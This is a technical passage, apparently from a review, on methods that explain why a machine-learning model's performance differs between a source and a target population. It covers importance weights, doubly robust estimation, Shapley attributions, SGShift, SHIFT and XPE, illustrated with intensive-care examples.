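| 2 | 54.6 | 18 |

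In the running Gaussian example, δ = 2, so 1,000 source cases give an effective sample size of about 18 for estimating the loss on the target's inputs. Several small shifts can reduce the effective sample size as much as one large shift. If the variables are independent, their average squared weights multiply, so sixteen variables that each shift by half a standard deviation also reduce it from 1,000 to about 18.

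An effective sample size calculated from the data is usually too high when the shift is large. At δ = 2, half of the average squared weight comes from values of x above 4, and a sample of 1,000 source cases has only about a 3% chance of containing one. Without such a case, the weights appear less variable than they are.

Zhang and colleagues checked their weights in a linear Gaussian simulation with 10,000 cases from each environment. The estimated Shapley values matched the exact formulas apart from some random error, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weights. They list the variance of the weights as a limitation and suggest better density estimation as a possible remedy. This could reduce errors in the estimated ratios, but it would not raise the effective sample sizes in the table, which already assume perfect ratios.

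### What to do without overlap

Reweighting cannot create cases that the source lacks, so Zhang and colleagues assume that any value a mechanism can produce in the target is also possible under the source's version of that mechanism. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assume this overlap in both directions, since some of their weights turn target cases into source cases.

Their confidence intervals require the stronger condition that the probability that a case comes from the target, given its explanatory variables, always stays between some small ε and 1 − ε. Two normal distributions with different means never satisfy this, because a case far enough out in a tail almost certainly comes from one of them. The violation may matter little for small shifts, but an analyst should not trust the intervals at δ = 2.

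Capping the largest weights is one response to poor overlap. In the Gaussian example, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 18 to about 154. However, the reweighted source cases then have a mean of 1.56 instead of 2, so they represent a smaller shift than the one that took place.

Analysts can also drop cases from regions where one sample is sparse. Dropping cases with x above 3 removes 16% of the target's cases, but these account for 40% of the gap, which is then left unexplained. DISDE instead reduces the weight of such cases gradually through its shared input distribution, and keeps their contribution in the total through its third term.

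The remaining option is to let a regression model extrapolate. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues advise against this unless the analyst has a credible parametric model, such as a known linear relation. A flexible model will produce predicted losses for unobserved combinations, but the analyst has no source data to check them against.

### Predicting the loss with regressions

Regression can estimate the loss without weighting the cases. To estimate the loss with the target's inputs and the source's relation between inputs and outcomes, an analyst fits a regression on the source data that predicts the loss from the inputs, then averages its predictions over the target's cases. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues describe this as essentially a nonparametric version of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition from labour economics.

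Hybrids with more mechanisms need a chain of regressions. Suppose that age affects vital signs and both affect death, and that the analyst wants the loss if only the mechanism for vital signs had changed. There are three steps:

1. In the source, fit a regression g₂ that predicts the loss from age and vital signs.
2. In the target, fit a regression g₁ that predicts the output of g₂ from age.
3. Average g₁ over the source's patients.

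The first step uses the source's mortality, the second uses the target's vital signs, and the third uses the source's ages. The analyst needs to know only an order in which causes come before their effects, because each regression can use all the earlier variables. When the method of Quintas-Martinez and colleagues is applied to a performance gap, the outcome is the loss.

Regressions avoid large weights, but any systematic error in their predictions carries over directly to the estimate. Flexible methods introduce such errors because they smooth the data to avoid overfitting.

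### Combining regressions and weights

The two routes fail for different reasons, and one formula can protect against either failure. For the two-part split, it is

E₁[g(X)] + E₀[a(X) · (loss − g(X))]

where g is the regression and a is the estimated weight. The first term is the regression estimate. The second takes the regression's errors on source cases, where the true losses are available, and reweights them to resemble the target.

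If g is right, its errors average zero at every x, so the second term vanishes whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term removes exactly the error that g introduced. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be correct.

Suppose the regression and the weights are both slightly wrong in the toy intensive-care example. The regression predicts a loss of 0.15 for older patients when the true loss is 0.16, and the weight for older patients is 1.5 when it should be 1.67. Used alone, the regression underestimates the hybrid loss by 0.005, and the weights underestimate it by 0.008. The combined formula underestimates it by only 0.0005.

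The error is so small because it is an average of products. If γ and α are the true regression and the true weight, the formula's bias is

E₀[(a − α) · (γ − g)]

Among the source's patients, 30% are older, the weight is wrong by 0.167 and the regression by 0.01, and multiplying the three gives 0.0005.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues extend the formula to any number of mechanisms. For the hybrid in which only the mechanism for vital signs changes, it becomes

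E₀[g₁] + E₁[a₁ · (g₂ − g₁)] + E₀[a₂ · (loss − g₂)]

The weight a₁ makes the target's ages resemble the source's, and the weight a₂ is the density ratio for vital signs given age. The estimate is correct if either the regression g₁ or the weight a₁ is correct, and either the regression g₂ or the weight a₂ is correct. This property is called multiple robustness. If g₂ and a₂ are both wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, even if g₁ and a₁ are perfect.

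In a chain of regressions, errors in g₂ normally carry over into g₁, because g₁ is fitted to the output of g₂. Here g₁ only has to predict that output correctly. If g₂ models the loss poorly but a₂ is right, the last term corrects the resulting error.

Combining regression with weighting takes more computation than weighting alone. With four explanatory variables, each hybrid may need four regressions and four weights, for a total of up to 256 fitted models, compared with at most ten classifiers for weighting alone. Neighbouring mechanisms from the same environment can share a step, which reduces the number. If all the explanatory variables are independent, each hybrid needs only one regression and one weight.

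### Why debiasing and cross-fitting matter

The correction term is useful even when no part of the model is badly wrong. With n cases, the sampling error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the errors of flexible machine-learning models usually shrink more slowly. A plug-in estimator inserts the fitted regression or weights directly into the formula, so its error also shrinks at the slower rate. Its confidence interval can then be narrow but centred on the wrong value. A debiased estimator adds the correction term, which removes most of this error.

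Suppose that the errors of the regression and the weights both shrink in proportion to n^(−0.3). Taking the constants of proportionality as 1, each error is about 0.063 at n = 10,000. Their product is about 0.004, which is smaller than the sampling error of 0.01 and shrinks faster as n grows. Either the regression or the weights can be quite inaccurate if the other is accurate enough.

Cross-fitting prevents a different error, which arises when a model makes predictions for the cases it was trained on. A flexible model partly memorises those cases, so its errors on them are too small to show how much correction it needs. To cross-fit with five folds, the analyst trains the models on four fifths of the data, applies them to the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has predictions from models that were not trained on it. Cai and colleagues describe the same procedure for the classifier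 used to compute DISDE's weights. With plenty of data, a single split into training and evaluation sets is enough.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, tested whether debiasing produces confidence intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate. They simulated data with four normally distributed inputs and outcomes from a logistic regression, and varied both the input means and the regression coefficients between the environments. They fitted their models on 80% of the cases and calculated 90% confidence intervals from the rest. As the samples grew, the share of debiased intervals that contained the true value approached 90%, while the share for plug-in intervals did not.

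The conditions favoured the debiased method because the candidate models included logistic regression, the form that had generated the outcomes. This may be why the contrast is informative, since the plug-in intervals failed even under these conditions.

Weighting alone can also achieve the smallest possible variance in large samples, as Cai and colleagues prove for DISDE's estimator. Their proof assumes that a kernel smoother estimates the classifier's probabilities, and its conditions on the amount of smoothing become harder to meet as the number of input variables grows.

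### Confidence intervals for Shapley values

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of hybrid losses. If the estimates of those losses are approximately normal in large samples, the estimated Shapley value is too, and its standard error gives a confidence interval. However, the loss estimates use the same cases, so their errors are correlated. With five mechanisms, an explicit formula for the standard error would need a 32 by 32 table of variances and covariances.

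Quintas-Martinez and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap to avoid the table. In each repetition, every case gets a random multiplier with mean 0 and variance 1, and the same multiplier perturbs that case's contribution to all of the hybrid estimates. The analyst recalculates the Shapley values in each repetition and uses each value's standard deviation across repetitions as its standard error. The repetitions take little compute because nothing has to be refitted.

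When there are too many subsets to evaluate, Feng and colleagues evaluate a random sample of them and widen the intervals to allow for the rest. With or without this widening, the intervals don't account for errors from a wrong causal graph or missing overlap.

### Tests of the combined estimator

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues first simulated an outcome that depends on two variables, X₁ and X₂, where X₁ also affects X₂. They drew two samples of 1,000 cases each, changing the variance of X₁, the effect of X₁ on X₂, and the effect of X₂² on the outcome between them, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated Shapley value of the outcome's mechanism. The true value, calculated from the simulation's formulas, is −0.65.

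| Models for the regressions and weights | Regression only | Weights only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correctly specified | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Weights misspecified | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Regression misspecified | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Both misspecified | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Neural networks | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

The researchers misspecified a model by leaving out its squared terms. The combined estimator was about as accurate as the better of the two routes in every row, and clearly more accurate than either with neural networks. When both parts were misspecified, its error was one and a half times as large as with correct models.

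The results for X₁ are less encouraging. Its true share is only 0.054, but the combined estimator's average error was 0.072 or 0.073 in the first three rows and the last two, so always reporting zero would have been more accurate. Debiasing cannot remove this error because it comes mostly from sampling noise in X₁, which only more data would reduce.

A second simulation used chains of 10 to 100 variables, with 2,000 cases in each sample. The researchers moved the mean of one mechanism in ten by 0.2. They then estimated each mechanism's contribution by changing the mechanisms in causal order, instead of calculating Shapley values, and measured the largest error in any contribution. With 10 variables, the average largest error was 0.051 for regression, 0.041 for weighting and 0.030 for the combination. With 100 variables, the figures were 0.053, 0.055 and 0.044. The number of repetitions is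 500 in the paper's text but 5,000 in the table's caption.

The combination did best even though both kinds of model had the correct form, because both used a penalty that biases coefficients towards zero. But each link in the chain halves the effect of a shift, so a shift three links from the outcome changes it by only 0.025, less than the combined estimator's average largest error.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues implemented their estimator in DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, so analysts do not have to program the nested regressions themselves. Analysts still have to supply the causal structure and choose suitable models.

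### Checks to report with an attribution

The weights for each hybrid should average close to 1, and analysts should report the largest weights and the effective sample size. If a few cases dominate one hybrid, they can distort all of the Shapley values, since each value uses every hybrid. The estimate for the coalition of all mechanisms can be checked directly, because the reweighted source loss should match the loss observed in the target.

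Cai and colleagues recommend checking the classifiers for balance, overlap and calibration, as researchers do with propensity scores (the probabilities of treatment in causal inference). For balance, the reweighted source should resemble the target on each variable. The average predicted probability of coming from the target should also equal the target's share of the pooled data. Calibration matters most near 0 and 1, where a change in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds and hence the weight.

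High accuracy in a classifier trained to tell the samples apart may indicate poor overlap. Cai and colleagues also warn against including a variable that identifies the dataset. A hospital code, for example, would let the classifier separate the samples perfectly and leave no overlap, even if the patients were identical.

Each share should come with a confidence interval and a description of how the analyst split the data. Repeating the analysis with a different type of classifier is also worthwhile. In the first simulation of Quintas-Martinez and colleagues, one hybrid changed only the outcome's mechanism. The average error in estimating the outcome's mean on that hybrid was 0.065 with weights from a correctly specified logistic classifier and 0.265 with weights from gradient boosting, although the data came from the same distributions. The combined estimator's error was about 0.06 with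 either classifier.

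## Attributing the gap to single variables and to subgroups

Concept shift covers every change in P(Y | X), so finding that it caused most of a gap leaves many possible repairs. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes: an input's effect may really differ between the environments, one environment may measure an input less accurately or define the outcome differently, or the model may lack a variable that predicts the outcome. Shapley values for causal mechanisms do not distinguish these causes, because the outcome has only one mechanism. If a model has 30 inputs and the effect of one changes, they still assign the whole contribution to P(Y | X).

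Attributing a shift in P(Y | X) to a single input requires a further definition, because P(Y | X) depends on all the inputs together. It is not obvious what it would mean for P(Y | X) to shift only with respect to kidney failure, for example.

### A concept shift in only some variables

The Oaxaca–Blinder method can attribute the gap to single variables if the expected loss is linear in the inputs, R_d(x) = β_d · x. Variable j then contributes β₀ⱼ(E₁[Xⱼ] − E₀[Xⱼ]) to covariate shift and (β₁ⱼ − β₀ⱼ)E₁[Xⱼ] to concept shift. But losses are seldom linear, and even a linear model has a quadratic loss under squared error. The amounts for categorical variables also depend on an arbitrary baseline, as they did for the professors' degrees.

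Without linearity, using the target's outcome rates given only a chosen subset s of the variables, p₁(y | x_s), can indicate a shift when nothing has changed. Suppose that kidney failure and heart failure are independent and that each affects half of the patients. In both environments, 10% of patients with neither condition die, 20% of those with one, and 40% of those with both. The death rate among all patients with kidney failure is then 30%. Using that rate for each of them would raise the estimated risk of those without heart failure from 20% to 30% and lower that of the others from 40% to 30%.

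Feng and colleagues avoid this by keeping the source's risk in the definition. Write q(x) for the probability of the outcome at x in the source. A concept shift with respect to the variables in s, which they call a partial outcome shift, replaces the source's outcome distribution with

p_s(y | x) = p₁(y | x_s, q(x))

Applying it means grouping the target's patients by the chosen variables and source risk, then assigning each group its death rate in the target. If P(Y | X) has not changed, this rate equals q(x), so the partial shift has no effect. Statisticians revise clinical risk scores in a similar way, by refitting the outcome to the old score and a few extra variables. With no extra variables, the definition reduces to recalibrating the old risks.

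### Three aggregate terms

Feng and colleagues use this definition in a hierarchical decomposition, which first divides the gap into three terms and then ranks the variables within two of them. The analyst sorts the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and conditional covariates Z, such as diagnoses. The joint distribution is then P(W) · P(Z | W) · P(Y | W, Z), and the terms are

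baseline = E₁₀₀[loss] − E₀₀₀[loss]

conditional covariates = E₁₁₀[loss] − E₁₀₀[loss]

outcome = E₁₁₁[loss] − E₁₁₀[loss]

The three digits show whether each factor, in the order above, comes from the target (1) or the source (0). The factors change in a fixed order, so the outcome term measures concept shift on the target's inputs, as in the first version of the two-term formula.

A rough ordering, in which W comes before Z and Z before Y, replaces the full causal graph. If Z consists of treatments, the second term reflects a change in who receives them and the third a change in how well they work. Analysts who don't know even this ordering can let W be the variables, such as sex and race, within which they want the model's loss to be the same everywhere, and use Z to explain why it is not. Putting more variables in W makes it easier to tell the variables in Z apart, but makes the change in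 loss harder to estimate and can widen the confidence intervals.

### Scoring a partial shift

For the second term, the candidate shifts are

p_s(z | w) = p₁(z_s | w) · p₀(z_rest | z_s, w)

Each candidate treats its chosen variables as causes of the rest, so one may treat kidney failure as a cause of anaemia while another assumes the reverse. They cannot both be right, so the method needs a way to measure how well each one fits.

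Let Δ be the change in expected loss from the complete shift at a given point, and Δ_s the change from the candidate. The score is

v(s) = 1 − E₁[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E₁[Δ²]

A point is a value of W for the second term and a value of W and Z together for the third. The score is 1 if the candidate reproduces the change in loss at every point and 0 if it does no better than assuming no change. It extends the R² of ordinary regression. The Shapley value divides the score among the variables.

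An example from Feng and colleagues shows why they do not simply rank candidates by how much they raise the average loss. Z₁ is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. Z₂ is the absolute value of Z₁. The model makes no error when Z₁ is positive and has an average squared error of 1 when it is negative. (The paper prints means of 1 and 2, but its results match means of 0 and 1.)

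The shift lowers the average loss from 0.5 to 0.159, and the candidate with Z₁ as the cause reproduces this exactly. The candidate with Z₂ as the cause leaves the loss at 0.5, because in the source each absolute value is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative number. Ranking the candidates by increase in loss therefore wrongly puts Z₂ first. The new score is 1 for Z₁ and 0 for Z₂.

Comparing each candidate with the known change in average loss would also have revealed the error here. The score is a stricter test because it compares the two at every point, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel.

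The Shapley values within a term, together with the score for the empty subset, add up to 1 rather than to an amount of loss. Because the score squares the differences, it does not show whether a variable raised or lowered the loss. The method also cannot rank the baseline variables, because it uses them to define the points at which it compares the losses.

### When the source risk reveals another variable

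The definition of a partial concept shift also has a weakness, which the example of patients with kidney and heart failure shows if the model predicts the source's risks exactly and the loss is squared error. In the first version, every group has a 20% risk in the source, and the risk of all kidney patients rises to 30% in the target. Recalibration alone would give everyone a risk of 25%, which scores 0.5. Adding kidney failure to recalibration raises the score to 1, but adding heart failure instead leaves it at 0.5.

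In the second version, the source risks are again 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. In the target, the risk rises by 10 percentage points for kidney patients, to 30% for those without heart failure and 50% for those with it. Recalibration now scores 0.55, and adding *either* diagnosis raises the score to 1.

| Risks in the source | Recalibration | Kidney failure | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
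| 10%, 20%, 20% and 40% | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Heart failure gets as much credit as kidney failure even though its effect has not changed. A patient with heart failure and a source risk of 20% does not have kidney failure, because having both would make the risk 40%. Heart failure and the source risk are therefore enough to identify who has kidney failure. The result is correct as a guide to repair, since revising the model with either diagnosis would work, but it would mislead an analyst looking for the cause. The problem should be smaller with many inputs, because the source risk then reveals less about any one of them.

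### Simulations of the hierarchical method

In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, Z₁ influences Z₂, both influence the outcome, and only the distribution of Z₁ shifts. Their method ranked Z₁ first, but three simpler methods ranked Z₂ first: a test for differences in means, an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and a Shapley method based on the average loss.

Another simulation changed only the outcome's relation to its inputs. In the 2024 preprint, the coefficient of Z₁ in a logistic regression falls from 0.4 to −0.4 and that of Z₂ from 2 to 0.8. A logistic model with interaction terms ranked Z₂ first, since its coefficient changed more, but the hierarchical method ranked Z₁ first. This is probably because Z₂ contributes most to the source risk, so recalibrating that risk already accounts for much of the drop in its coefficient, while no recalibration can reverse the sign of Z₁'s coefficient.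 The main text of the conference version prints different coefficients, which do not match its description of the results, but its appendix repeats those of the preprint.

To test whether the rankings were useful, they fitted a new model on target data, using the source risk, W and the variables that each method ranked highest. With one variable, the hierarchical method's choice gave an accuracy of 86%, compared with 82% for each of the four alternatives. With three variables, three of the alternatives also reached 86%. Retraining on all the features gave 84%. This test favours the hierarchical method somewhat, because its partial shifts have the same form as the revised models.

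The computation is heavy but manageable. For a dataset with 34 features, sampling 3,000 subsets produced only 131 distinct ones, and each took about 160 seconds to score. Scoring them one after another would take nearly six hours, but they can be scored in parallel.

### A sparse correction to the source model

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, assume that only a few features' relations to the outcome have changed. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model f and adds a correction for the target:

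g(E₁[Y | x]) = f(x) + φ(x) · δ

Here g is a link function, such as the log odds for a binary outcome, and f is on the same scale. The vector φ(x) lists simple functions of the features. Most entries of δ are zero, and the nonzero entries show which features' relation to the outcome has changed. The analyst estimates δ from labelled target data with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which sets small entries to exactly zero.

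In the second version of the kidney example, the log odds of death rise by 0.54 for kidney patients without heart failure and by 0.41 for those with it, and stay the same for everyone else. With enough data, SGShift would select kidney failure and either leave out heart failure or give it a small coefficient.

If the source model fits its own data poorly, δ may also correct errors that existed before the shift. A second version of the method therefore adds a correction ω that applies in both environments, while δ applies only in the target. This version penalizes δ more heavily, so the fit tends to use ω for errors common to both environments.

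A third version adds protection against false selections. It creates a knockoff of each feature, which is a synthetic copy with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. The method selects a feature only if its coefficient is clearly larger than its knockoff's. The knockoffs are random, so the analyst repeats the procedure B times and keeps the features selected in at least a fraction π of the runs. If an unchanged feature has a probability of at most α of being selected in one run, and there are m such features, Lyu and colleagues bound the expected number of false selections by

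m · exp(−2B(π − α)²)

For 30 unchanged features, α = 0.1, π = 0.5 and 20 runs, the bound is 0.05 false selections. The proof treats the runs as independent, but they all use the same target data, so a feature that looks important in those data by chance may be selected in most of the runs. Without independence, only the bound from Markov's inequality remains, which is mα/π, or 6 false selections in this example. The bound on the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false, also assumes independence.

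They tested SGShift on three medical datasets, using real inputs but simulating the outcomes so that they knew which features had shifted. The table shows the share of shifted features each method found when allowed to select 10% of the unchanged ones, averaged over settings in which the source model had a different form from the model that generated the outcomes. The last column gives the best of three comparison methods, all of which train separate models on the source and the target.

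| Data | Basic SGShift | With knockoffs | With knockoffs and ω | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions | 43% | 66% | 71% | 33% |
| COVID-19 hospitalisations | 47% | 89% | 84% | 46% |
| Hospital costs | 65% | 89% | 91% | 56% |

The advantage is large, but the simulated shifts were additive changes in a few features, the form that SGShift assumes. According to the abstract, SGShift finds more than 90% of shifted features, but on the diabetes data the best average was 82%, even when the source model had the correct form. Because the false-positive rate was fixed at 10%, these results also do not test the bound on false selections.

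Lyu and colleagues then applied SGShift to the real outcomes. Correcting a few features recovered much of the difference in log loss between a source-trained and a target-trained model, while correcting more features added little or even increased the loss. This supports the sparsity assumption in these datasets. For COVID-19, they compared patients diagnosed before 2022 with those diagnosed in January 2022, early in the Omicron wave. The top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly associated with hospital admission. This fits other evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less readily.

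SGShift describes how P(Y | X) changed, but not how the change affected the original model's loss. To attribute the gap, an analyst would still have to calculate the loss with and without each correction.

### Site characteristics and temporal properties

An earlier method, from *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2021), applies Shapley values to shifts in categorical characteristics of the sites. Feng and colleagues describe the value of a subset of these variables as the change in overall performance under a hypothetical shift in them, similar in form to the partial covariate shift above. This is the Shapley method that ranked Z₂ first in Feng and colleagues' simulation, because it does not check whether the hypothetical shift fits the data.

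The method's shares are in units of performance and keep their signs, so an analyst can compare them directly with the gap. If the variables are categorical, the analyst can reweight cases by counting how often each combination of values occurs at each site. But the method covers only covariate shift, so it doesn't explain any gap that remains after matching the sites' characteristics.

Time-Series Shift Attribution (ICLR 2025) attributes a drop in performance to temporal properties of the data. This suits models that take sequences as input, because a ranking of single columns would be hard to interpret if every hourly blood pressure reading were a separate column.

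### Subgroups that the average hides

All of these methods explain a change for the whole population, but a change in the average can conceal larger changes within it. Suppose that the mix of ages is the same in both environments:

| Patients | Share | Source loss | Target loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| 60 and over | 40% | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| All | 100% | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0 |

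If age is the only input, the covariate-shift and concept-shift terms are both zero, even though the loss has nearly doubled for the younger patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical readmission model with an overall accuracy of 85% at one hospital and 83% at another, but its accuracy could be much worse for one subgroup.

Their method is called SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT). Four of these researchers also worked on the hierarchical decomposition. They now say that it generally needs large datasets and that its confidence intervals do not provide valid tests of whether a variable explains anything. SHIFT replaces the decomposition's estimates with hypothesis tests, which need less data because each has only a yes-or-no result.

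The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering, as a share ε of the population, and the largest increase in loss that is tolerable, τ. The first stage tests two null hypotheses. They state that in every subgroup A that makes up more than ε of both environments,

covariate shift: E₁[R₀ | A] − E₀[R₀ | A] ≤ τ

concept shift: E₁[R₁ − R₀ | A] ≤ τ

where R_d(x) is again the expected loss at x in environment d. With τ = 0.03 and enough data, the test for concept shift would reject its hypothesis in the example above, because the loss of the younger patients has risen by 0.04. The two tests are separate because covariate shift may harm one subgroup and concept shift another. A rejection means that some subgroup has suffered a large increase in loss, without requiring the test to identify all of its members.

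The second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate subset s, it tests whether the partial shift accounts for the increase in every subgroup. For concept shift, the null hypothesis is

E₁[R₁ − R_s | A] ≤ τ

where R_s is the expected loss under the partial shift, defined from the chosen variables and the source risk as before. For covariate shift, the test compares the expected source loss R₀ in each subgroup under the target's inputs and under the candidate's. SHIFT flags a subset as a possible explanation if the test does *not* reject it.

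This reverses the usual meaning of a test result. In a small sample the tests reject few hypotheses, so SHIFT may flag almost every candidate, and a long list of possible explanations may only mean that there is too little data. The hypothesis is also one-sided, so a candidate that predicts a much larger increase in loss than the one observed passes the test even though it fits badly.

Within a subgroup, the covariate tests can also indicate harm from a shift that leaves the model's overall loss unchanged. Suppose that patients over 75 have a higher loss, that living in a rural area has no effect on it, and that age and residence are independent. Consider the subgroup of all patients aged 75 or under and those over 75 who live in a city. If more of the target's patients live in cities, a larger share of this subgroup is over 75, so its average loss rises. Singh and colleagues call this collider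 bias, and they remove features that are uncorrelated with the loss before running the tests.

### When two correlated variables shift together

The methods differ most clearly when related variables change together. Suppose kidney failure causes anaemia, and in both environments anaemia affects 80% of patients with kidney failure and 10% of the others. Kidney failure rises from 20% of patients in the source to 40% in the target, so anaemia rises from 24% to 38%. The model's expected loss is 0.20 for patients with kidney failure and 0.05 for the rest, whether or not they have anaemia. The average loss therefore rises from 0.08 to 0.11. A comparison of means would flag both conditions.

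The candidate that shifts only kidney failure reproduces the whole 0.03 increase in average loss. The candidate that shifts only anaemia is built as if anaemia caused kidney failure, so it raises the share of patients with kidney failure to 28.6% and the average loss by 0.013. The table shows the result each method would give if the probabilities were known exactly, with all patients in one baseline group for the hierarchical method.

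| Method | Kidney failure | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with the correct graph | 0.030 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the average loss, without a graph | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Hierarchical decomposition (share of the score) | 66% | 34% |
| SHIFT with τ = 0.02 | flagged | rejected |
| SGShift | not selected | not selected |

Both methods that rank variables without a graph put kidney failure first, but they also attribute some of the increase in loss to anaemia, which has no effect on the loss and whose mechanism has not changed. The hierarchical method attributes more to anaemia than the other method does because squaring the differences raises the score of a partial explanation. Anaemia alone accounts for 43% of the increase but scores 0.67. SHIFT rejects anaemia because, among patients with anaemia, the anaemia candidate predicts a loss 0.026 below the true one. With few patients, the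 test might not detect this difference, and SHIFT would then flag both conditions. SGShift selects neither because P(Y | X) is the same in both environments.

Correlated variables also make concept shift hard to attribute. If two diagnoses almost always occur together, the target data contain little information about which one's effect has changed. The penalty in basic SGShift tends to keep one of them, and a slightly different sample could lead it to keep the other. Adding knockoffs may cause SGShift to drop both, since a knockoff copy that preserves such a strong correlation is nearly identical to the original variable. The hierarchical method would divide the credit about equally, and SHIFT would flag each diagnosis as a sufficient explanation. To separate them, an analyst needs patients who have only one of the diagnoses, or outside knowledge of what changed.

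## Explaining a gap without outcome labels from the target

The methods described so far need outcomes from the target because they measure the loss in both environments. Until those outcomes arrive, an analyst has only the target's inputs and must estimate the gap before explaining it.

### Why the inputs are not enough

In the toy intensive-care example, half of the target's patients are over 75. The gap is 0.0225 if the death rate of these patients is still 20%, and 0.0525 if it has risen to 30%. The inputs and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, so no calculation on unlabelled data can tell them apart. If the death rates in both age groups could take any value, the gap could lie anywhere between −0.06 and 0.69, and a larger unlabelled sample would not narrow this range.

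Without outcome labels from the target, an analyst can still estimate the covariate-shift term of the two-term formula, E₁[R₀] − E₀[R₀], if the two environments overlap. This term needs only the target's inputs and the source's relation between inputs and outcome. The difficulty is the concept-shift term, E₁[R₁ − R₀], because it also depends on the target's relation, R₁, and unlabelled data provide no information about R₁.

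An analyst therefore has to restrict how P(Y | X) can change. The usual restrictions are that P(Y | X) stays the same or that P(X | Y) does. Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced a third, sparse joint shift, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. It lets the joint distribution of the outcome Y and a small set of features S change in any way, but requires the distribution of the other features given S and Y to stay the same. When S is empty, this is ordinary label shift.

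### Copying outcomes from matched cases

A fourth restriction concerns individual cases. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, treat the shift as something that happened to each case, such as dirt on a camera lens. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), has four steps:

1. Pair the source cases with the target cases so that the total cost is as small as possible, where the cost of a pair is usually the squared distance between its inputs. This is an optimal transport problem.
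2. Treat the source case paired with each target case as its version from before the shift, and copy that source case's outcome.
3. For each set K of features, give the model an input with the target's values for the features in K and the source's values for the rest. Calculate the loss against the copied outcome.
4. Divide the total change in this loss among the features with Shapley values.

The outcome stays fixed while the features change from their source values to their target values. The loss is that of a real source case before any feature changes, and the estimated loss on the target case after all of them have. P(Y | X) is not a player, so all of the estimated change goes to the features.

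The copied outcomes are right only for some kinds of shift. If 30% of source patients and 50% of target patients are over 75, the method has to pair 20 of every 100 target patients, all of them over 75, with younger source patients, of whom 5% died. The estimated death rate among the target's older patients is then 14%. The table compares the resulting estimate with the one from importance weights in three situations that produce the same inputs.

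| What happened in the target | True gap | Copied outcomes | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital admitted more older patients | 0.0225 | 0.0045 | 0.0225 |
| A software fault recorded some younger patients as older | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0225 |
| More older patients, whose death rate rose to 30% | 0.0525 | 0.0045 | 0.0225 |

Copying outcomes gives the right answer for the software fault and reweighting does for the change in admissions, but neither works when mortality has changed too. An analyst has to know which kind of shift took place before choosing a method, as with the failed join in the music service.

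Decker and colleagues assume that the shift is ε-approximately label-preserving, meaning that some function T turns the source's inputs into the target's and, for every x, the outcome distribution at T(x) in the target differs from the one at x in the source by at most ε in total variation. For a loss between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated target loss is then at most 2ε. When the hospital simply admits more older patients, ε is 0.15, the difference between death rates of 20% and 5%, so the theorem's bound is 0.30, while the actual error is 0.018.

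### Tests of XPE on images, speech and tables

Decker and colleagues used nine datasets and ten kinds of shift. On four image datasets, they applied eight corruptions, such as fog, added brightness and spatter on the lens, so they had the original version of each image. They restored sets of pixels to their original values and measured the correlation between the resulting reduction in loss and the attributions of those pixels.

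The correlations for XPE ranged from 0.25 for fog on chest X-rays to 0.82 for some corruptions of images of handwritten digits and clothing. Neither of the two baselines had a correlation above 0.32. One baseline takes the difference between the ordinary Shapley explanations of the two paired predictions, and the other keeps the explanation of the target prediction only for features whose distribution has shifted.

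In a second test, the researchers removed the 5% of pixels with the largest attributions and retrained the model. With XPE's attributions, the performance loss from the shift fell to between 20% and 48% of its original size on three of the image datasets, but only to 96% on the chest X-rays.

The speech test used a network trained to recognise spoken digits from men's voices only. As the share of women in the test data rose, XPE attributed more of the estimated change to the frequencies that distinguish men's voices from women's. The baselines did not respond to the rising share of women. Such a result could alert an engineer to a biased training set even when nobody has recorded the speakers' sex.

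The results for tabular data were much weaker. In four datasets, the researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and replaced them with the column's average. For two models on each dataset, they compared the attribution to that column with the actual change in loss, case by case. XPE's correlation was higher than both baselines' every time, but it was at most 0.12 in seven of the eight comparisons and 0.43 in the other. This shift should suit the method, because deleting a value does not change the patient's outcome. The pairing is more likely to explain the weak correlations, because an average contains no information about the particular value it replaced.

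Pairing also creates a problem in step 3 when the paired cases are different people, because the model then receives inputs that combine, for example, one patient's age with another's diagnoses. Its loss on these inputs may have little to do with its loss on real patients. This problem doesn't arise with corrupted images if the pairing matches each one to its original.

A variant, XPPE, replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, so it needs no copied outcomes. Its correlations were higher than XPE's in four of the eight tabular comparisons and lower in three. But XPPE explains a change in the model's confidence, which stays the same when mortality rises and nothing else changes.

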